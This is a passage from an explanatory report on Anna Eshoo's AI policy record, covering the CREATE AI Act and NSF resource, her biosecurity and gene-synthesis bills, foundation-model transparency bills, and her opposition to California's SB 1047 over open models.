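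The committee also moved the bill slightly towards openness. Under Obernolte's text, NSF was to encourage open-source versions of the tools for running the resource. An amendment by Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, extended this to anything contributed to the resource (House Science Committee, *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, 2026). Models count as resources under the new text, so NSF would encourage contributors to make them open where practicable. It could not require them to do so, and the bill does not define what makes a model open-source. The bill no longer includes the specific promises of structured access and a commons.

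The House had not voted on the bill by early September 2026, when LegiScan's *US HB2385* still listed the committee vote as the latest action. On 15 September, St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, reported little prospect of an early vote on AI regulation. CRA thought the bill would have to join a larger package to pass, as Eshoo's 2020 proposal had done. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan included the resource in such a package in June. That package is more contentious because it would also override state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) describes in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

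### The pilot and the operations centre

NSF has gone ahead with much of the plan without the act. NSF says its pilot has supported more than 800 research projects and has over 25 private-sector partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states took part in the first two and a half years. These numbers show demand for the resource, but they don't show how much computing power each project received or how many projects worked on safety.

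In September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced a five-year, $35 million NSF award to run a permanent operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Dan Stanzione, who heads the Texas centre, had sat on the task force. The new centre will run a single portal, train users and coordinate the companies, agencies and universities that supply the computers. Eshoo's bill gave the outside operator a similar role.

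The award comes to $7 million a year, little more than a tenth of what the task force thought an operator would need. It pays for coordination, so the computers and data must come from other federal programmes or from donors. Unless Congress passes the bill, NSF has no specific legal duty to keep the resource running after the award ends.

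## What did her other letters and bills say about AI risk and open models?

On 18 October 2022, four weeks after her letter on Stable Diffusion, Eshoo wrote to the same two offices about biological weapons. According to DataGuidance's notice *USA*, she said the government should be as vigilant about dual-use AI as about "physical resources such as molecules or biologics". She cited Stable Diffusion as a precedent for the harm that can follow when a developer releases a model without adequate safeguards.

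Her main example was software that designs molecules for new drugs. Such a program typically gives candidate molecules lower scores if they are likely to be poisonous. Anyone with the weights can reverse that rule and make the program search for poisons.

Stable Diffusion is only a partial precedent, because a design for a poison or a virus, unlike an abusive picture, can't do harm just by being shared. Someone must first make the substance, which takes materials, equipment and skill, so the government can also step in at the supplier or the laboratory. One of Eshoo's next two bills took this approach.

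### The biosecurity bills of July 2023

Eshoo introduced both bills on 18 July 2023, ten days before the CREATE AI Act. She wrote the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act with Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican. She warned in a statement (Vote Smart, *Reps Eshoo, Crenshaw Introduce Bill to Address AI Threats on Biosecurity*) that people could use AI to design lethal new agents or bring back some of history's worst pathogens.

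The bill required the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, a federal health official, to assess whether advances in AI could help someone develop pathogens or biological or chemical weapons. The text of the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* in AGORA gives "open-source artificial intelligence models" and large language models as examples of such advances. The bill allowed, but did not require, the official to include a summary of the findings in the National Health Security Strategy.

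This bill would have imposed duties only on the government, and companies could have kept publishing models during the assessment. Eshoo evidently still thought open models deserved attention in mid-2023. But she listed them alongside language models in general, and companies hosted many of the best-known language models on their own computers.

Her other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (2023), would have restricted physical materials. Under the bill, the health secretary would have required suppliers of custom DNA, and makers of the machines that build it, to screen for misuse. Laboratories order custom DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want, and the supplier screens the order by comparing that sequence with those of dangerous organisms. Ed Markey introduced the Senate version, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2400* (2023), a day after hers.

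The bill would have required federal agencies and anyone receiving federal money to buy only from companies that the government had verified. It also covered foreign suppliers that shipped to American customers. It exempted pieces too short to screen conclusively.

The bill does not mention AI. A supplier that screened its orders could catch a dangerous sequence whether the customer got it from an open model, a hosted one or a textbook. But a new design that resembles no known pathogen might pass screening, and DNA checks would not stop anyone from making the toxic chemicals that Eshoo had worried about in October.

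Both bills went to the House health subcommittee on 21 July 2023 and got no further, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) and ProPublica's *H.R.4702* (2023). Eshoo was the subcommittee's senior Democrat, but Republicans controlled the House.

Some of the ideas lasted longer. In *Brownley Leads Bipartisan, Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research*, from the Office of Rep. Julia Brownley, Markey said that President Biden's 2023 order on AI had advanced measures from the gene synthesis bill. President Trump later rescinded the order, according to a statement from Senator Jon Ossoff on Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, credits the Eshoo–Markey bill with first proposing mandatory screening. In January 2026 the group reported that DNA companies were still not required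 to screen. Testers had found several American firms willing to send fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking questions.

### The transparency bill

In December 2023 Eshoo joined Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, on a bill to make AI companies disclose information about their models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023) would have directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to write disclosure rules for foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The FTC would have considered asking companies for the sources of a model's training data, how they had filtered that data, the model's known risks, and how the model handled dangerous questions, including ones about biological or chemical synthesis. Companies would have published some of this information and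 given the rest to the FTC.

Under these rules, outsiders could have learned more about hosted systems such as DALL-E 2. A company's description of its own filtering would have been weaker evidence than the public dataset that Thiel searched, but outsiders could at least have questioned the description.

The bill's findings cite two copyright cases against Stability AI, but it might not have covered Stable Diffusion. It defined a foundation model as generally having at least a billion parameters, and Stability AI's smallest image models had fewer. A model also had to be good at, or easy to modify for, tasks that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health and safety, and an image generator does not obviously meet that test.

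The bill covered any company that provided "use of or services from" a model with more than 30,000 users or 100,000 outputs a month. That wording suits a hosted service but is harder to apply to a model that people download, because the developer can't count the outputs they generate on their own computers.

The bill would have directed the FTC to consider "alternative provisions" for open models, which could have been lighter or stricter. It did not itself exempt open models or restrict their release. Congress did not pass it, and Beyer introduced a new version in March 2026, more than a year after Eshoo left office.

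| | 2023 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those whose model has over 30,000 users or 100,000 outputs a month | Those whose model has over 10 million users or downloads a month, took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or has risky capabilities |
| Listed disclosures | FTC must consider them | FTC must include them |
| Open models | FTC must consider alternative provisions | "Fully open-source" models are exempt |

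The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) does not define "fully open-source". Since it counts downloads, it presumably covers some downloadable models. The exemption may therefore apply only to developers who publish their training data and code as well as the weights. That would fit the complaint in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026) that the public generally cannot find out what data companies train their models on. The new sponsors chose the exemption, so it is not evidence of what Eshoo would have wanted.

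### What SB 1047 required

Eshoo discussed open models again in August 2024, when she opposed SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or shut down the electric grid, and take reasonable care to reduce the risk. They would also have had to be able to shut down any covered model in their possession. The state attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules.

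Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) supported the bill in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* and pointed out that it did not require a licence. Because outsiders can alter an open model, the bill made a developer that spent more than $10 million on further training of someone else's model responsible for the result. If the outsider spent less, the original developer kept its duties.

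Stable Diffusion, the model Eshoo had complained about in 2022, would have fallen far below the bill's threshold. At $2 per chip per hour, its month of training on 4,000 chips would cost less than $6 million.

### The August letters

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on her own on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On 15 August, Eshoo and six other California Democrats joined Lofgren in urging Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. They saw "very little public safety benefit" in it, according to GovTech's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, and thought it put extreme dangers ahead of immediate problems such as deepfakes.

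That same day Wiener accepted several amendments that Anthropic had suggested. They removed a proposed state agency and the threat of perjury charges, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before a model had done harm. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote on their own to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the State Assembly. They welcomed the amendments but still wanted the legislature to reject the bill.

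In the letter to Rivas they called openness "critical to the transparency and safety of these systems" and credited open source and open science with many of AI's key advances. They cited a joint statement published by Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser. On 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) had also lobbied Wiener on SB 1047, writing that the bill needed changes to avoid harming the open-source community. Hugging Face distributes open models, so it had an obvious interest in the outcome.

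Lofgren and Eshoo admitted that malicious actors could abuse open models, but they objected that SB 1047 would give developers a reason to keep powerful models closed. KQED quoted critics who likewise expected the threat of lawsuits to discourage large companies from sharing software with smaller ones. Lofgren and Eshoo also feared that the largest firms would use their influence over regulators to protect their position.

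### The replies on open models

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) had already answered Lofgren's first letter, which Eshoo did not sign. He pointed out that a developer's duty to shut down a model ended once the model left its possession, for instance through open release. After the letter of 15 August, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, addressed Eshoo and the other signatories directly. Gandhi's main defence on this point, in *Setting the Record Straight*, was the $10 million rule, which moved responsibility to anyone who spent heavily on changing a model.

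These replies correct some exaggerations, but they don't remove the incentive that Lofgren and Eshoo described. Removing a model's safeguards can cost far less than $10 million, and the original developer still had to take reasonable care over copies altered for less than that. Keeping the weights private would often have been the safer legal choice.

Supporters of SB 1047 could reasonably accept that result for the most dangerous models. If a model could help someone kill thousands of people, and its developer couldn't make the safeguards last, a law that discouraged publishing it would be working as intended. Lofgren and Eshoo argued that the risk was still speculative and that other controls would work better. They did not say whether any model would be too dangerous to publish.

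They also argued that California could not keep out altered models, since someone in another state could put them online. Wiener noted that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. That would cover most firms able to spend $100 million on a model, but not an unknown programmer elsewhere who altered a published copy. The bill could have done more good when a model was first released, before copies spread.

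### Weapons and everyday abuse

Lofgren and Eshoo preferred to guard against weapons of mass destruction with federal rules on the physical tools needed to build them. Eshoo's gene synthesis bill took the same approach. But she and Lofgren also told Rivas that "robust controls" already covered many of the physical threats. DNA suppliers were an important exception, and Eshoo's bill to screen their orders had been stuck in a subcommittee for a year. Laboratory oversight is uneven too. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes it as a mixture of federal law, guidance and self-governance that varies with the experiment and the agents involved.

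Physical controls would also do little about some of the dangers SB 1047 covered, such as a cyberattack on a bank, which requires no DNA or rare chemicals.

Lofgren and Eshoo criticised the bill for neglecting "demonstratable misuse", such as scams and nonconsensual pornography, and said they would support a targeted approach to real harm. Pornography showing real people had been one of Eshoo's complaints about Stable Diffusion. Wiener replied that California usually handles such problems in separate bills, and listed several then before the legislature. One would extend the state's child pornography laws to AI-generated images, and another would make distributing sexual deepfakes a crime. Gandhi agreed that SB 1047 did not deal with these harms, but wanted laws against them as well as the dangers the bill did cover.

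### Evidence, timing and Congress

Lofgren and Eshoo called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and said the tests and standards that SB 1047 depended on were underdeveloped. They were right that the science was immature. Gandhi replied that leading companies had already promised the White House to test their models, and that federal guidance had come out in July. Wiener more accurately called the guidance a draft, and argued that a legislature that waited for settled standards would never act.

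The two members cited a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, which they said had debunked claims of "emergent capabilities" in language models. The paper showed that apparently sudden jumps in ability can result from how researchers score their tests. It did not show that models stop improving or cannot become dangerous, so it gives little reason to dismiss the risks SB 1047 addressed.

Lofgren and Eshoo also wanted California to leave the subject to Congress, although they had defended the state's privacy and clean air rules against federal interference. Wiener answered that Congress had passed almost no major technology law for decades, apart from the TikTok ban. His examples of congressional failure included net neutrality, on which Eshoo had introduced a federal bill in 2009. Gandhi added that Congress could always override a state law by passing its own.

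Lofgren and Eshoo supported parts of the bill, including its whistleblower protections and new public reporting requirement. They also backed research through CalCompute, a public computing cluster similar in purpose to the one in the CREATE AI Act, though they asked where the money would come from.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. MacKenzie reports in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* that Americans for Responsible Innovation soon afterwards asked the members who had sought the veto to pursue in Congress the parts of the bill they liked, including whistleblower protection.

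### How far the letters speak for Eshoo

The letter of 19 August is better evidence of Eshoo's views than the earlier one, because only she and one other person signed it. But she may not have written it, since the letter says that the Science Committee's Democratic staff, who worked for Lofgren, had advised on the bill "in no small part", and it lists one of them as the contact.

Eshoo does not appear to have publicly explained how her opposition to SB 1047 related to her letter on Stable Diffusion. *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024), the House Science Committee Democrats' statement on the veto, quotes only Lofgren.

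Eshoo belonged to the bipartisan House task force on AI, which published its report in December 2024. The task force found limited evidence for restricting open models at that time and recommended that the government keep monitoring their risks. The Commerce Department had reached much the same conclusion in July.

This finding is weak evidence of Eshoo's own views. The task force had 24 members, half from each party, and needed wording that all of them could accept. A member who opposed any controls could have agreed to it, and so could one who wanted controls on a few dangerous releases, because it left room for restrictions if the evidence changed.
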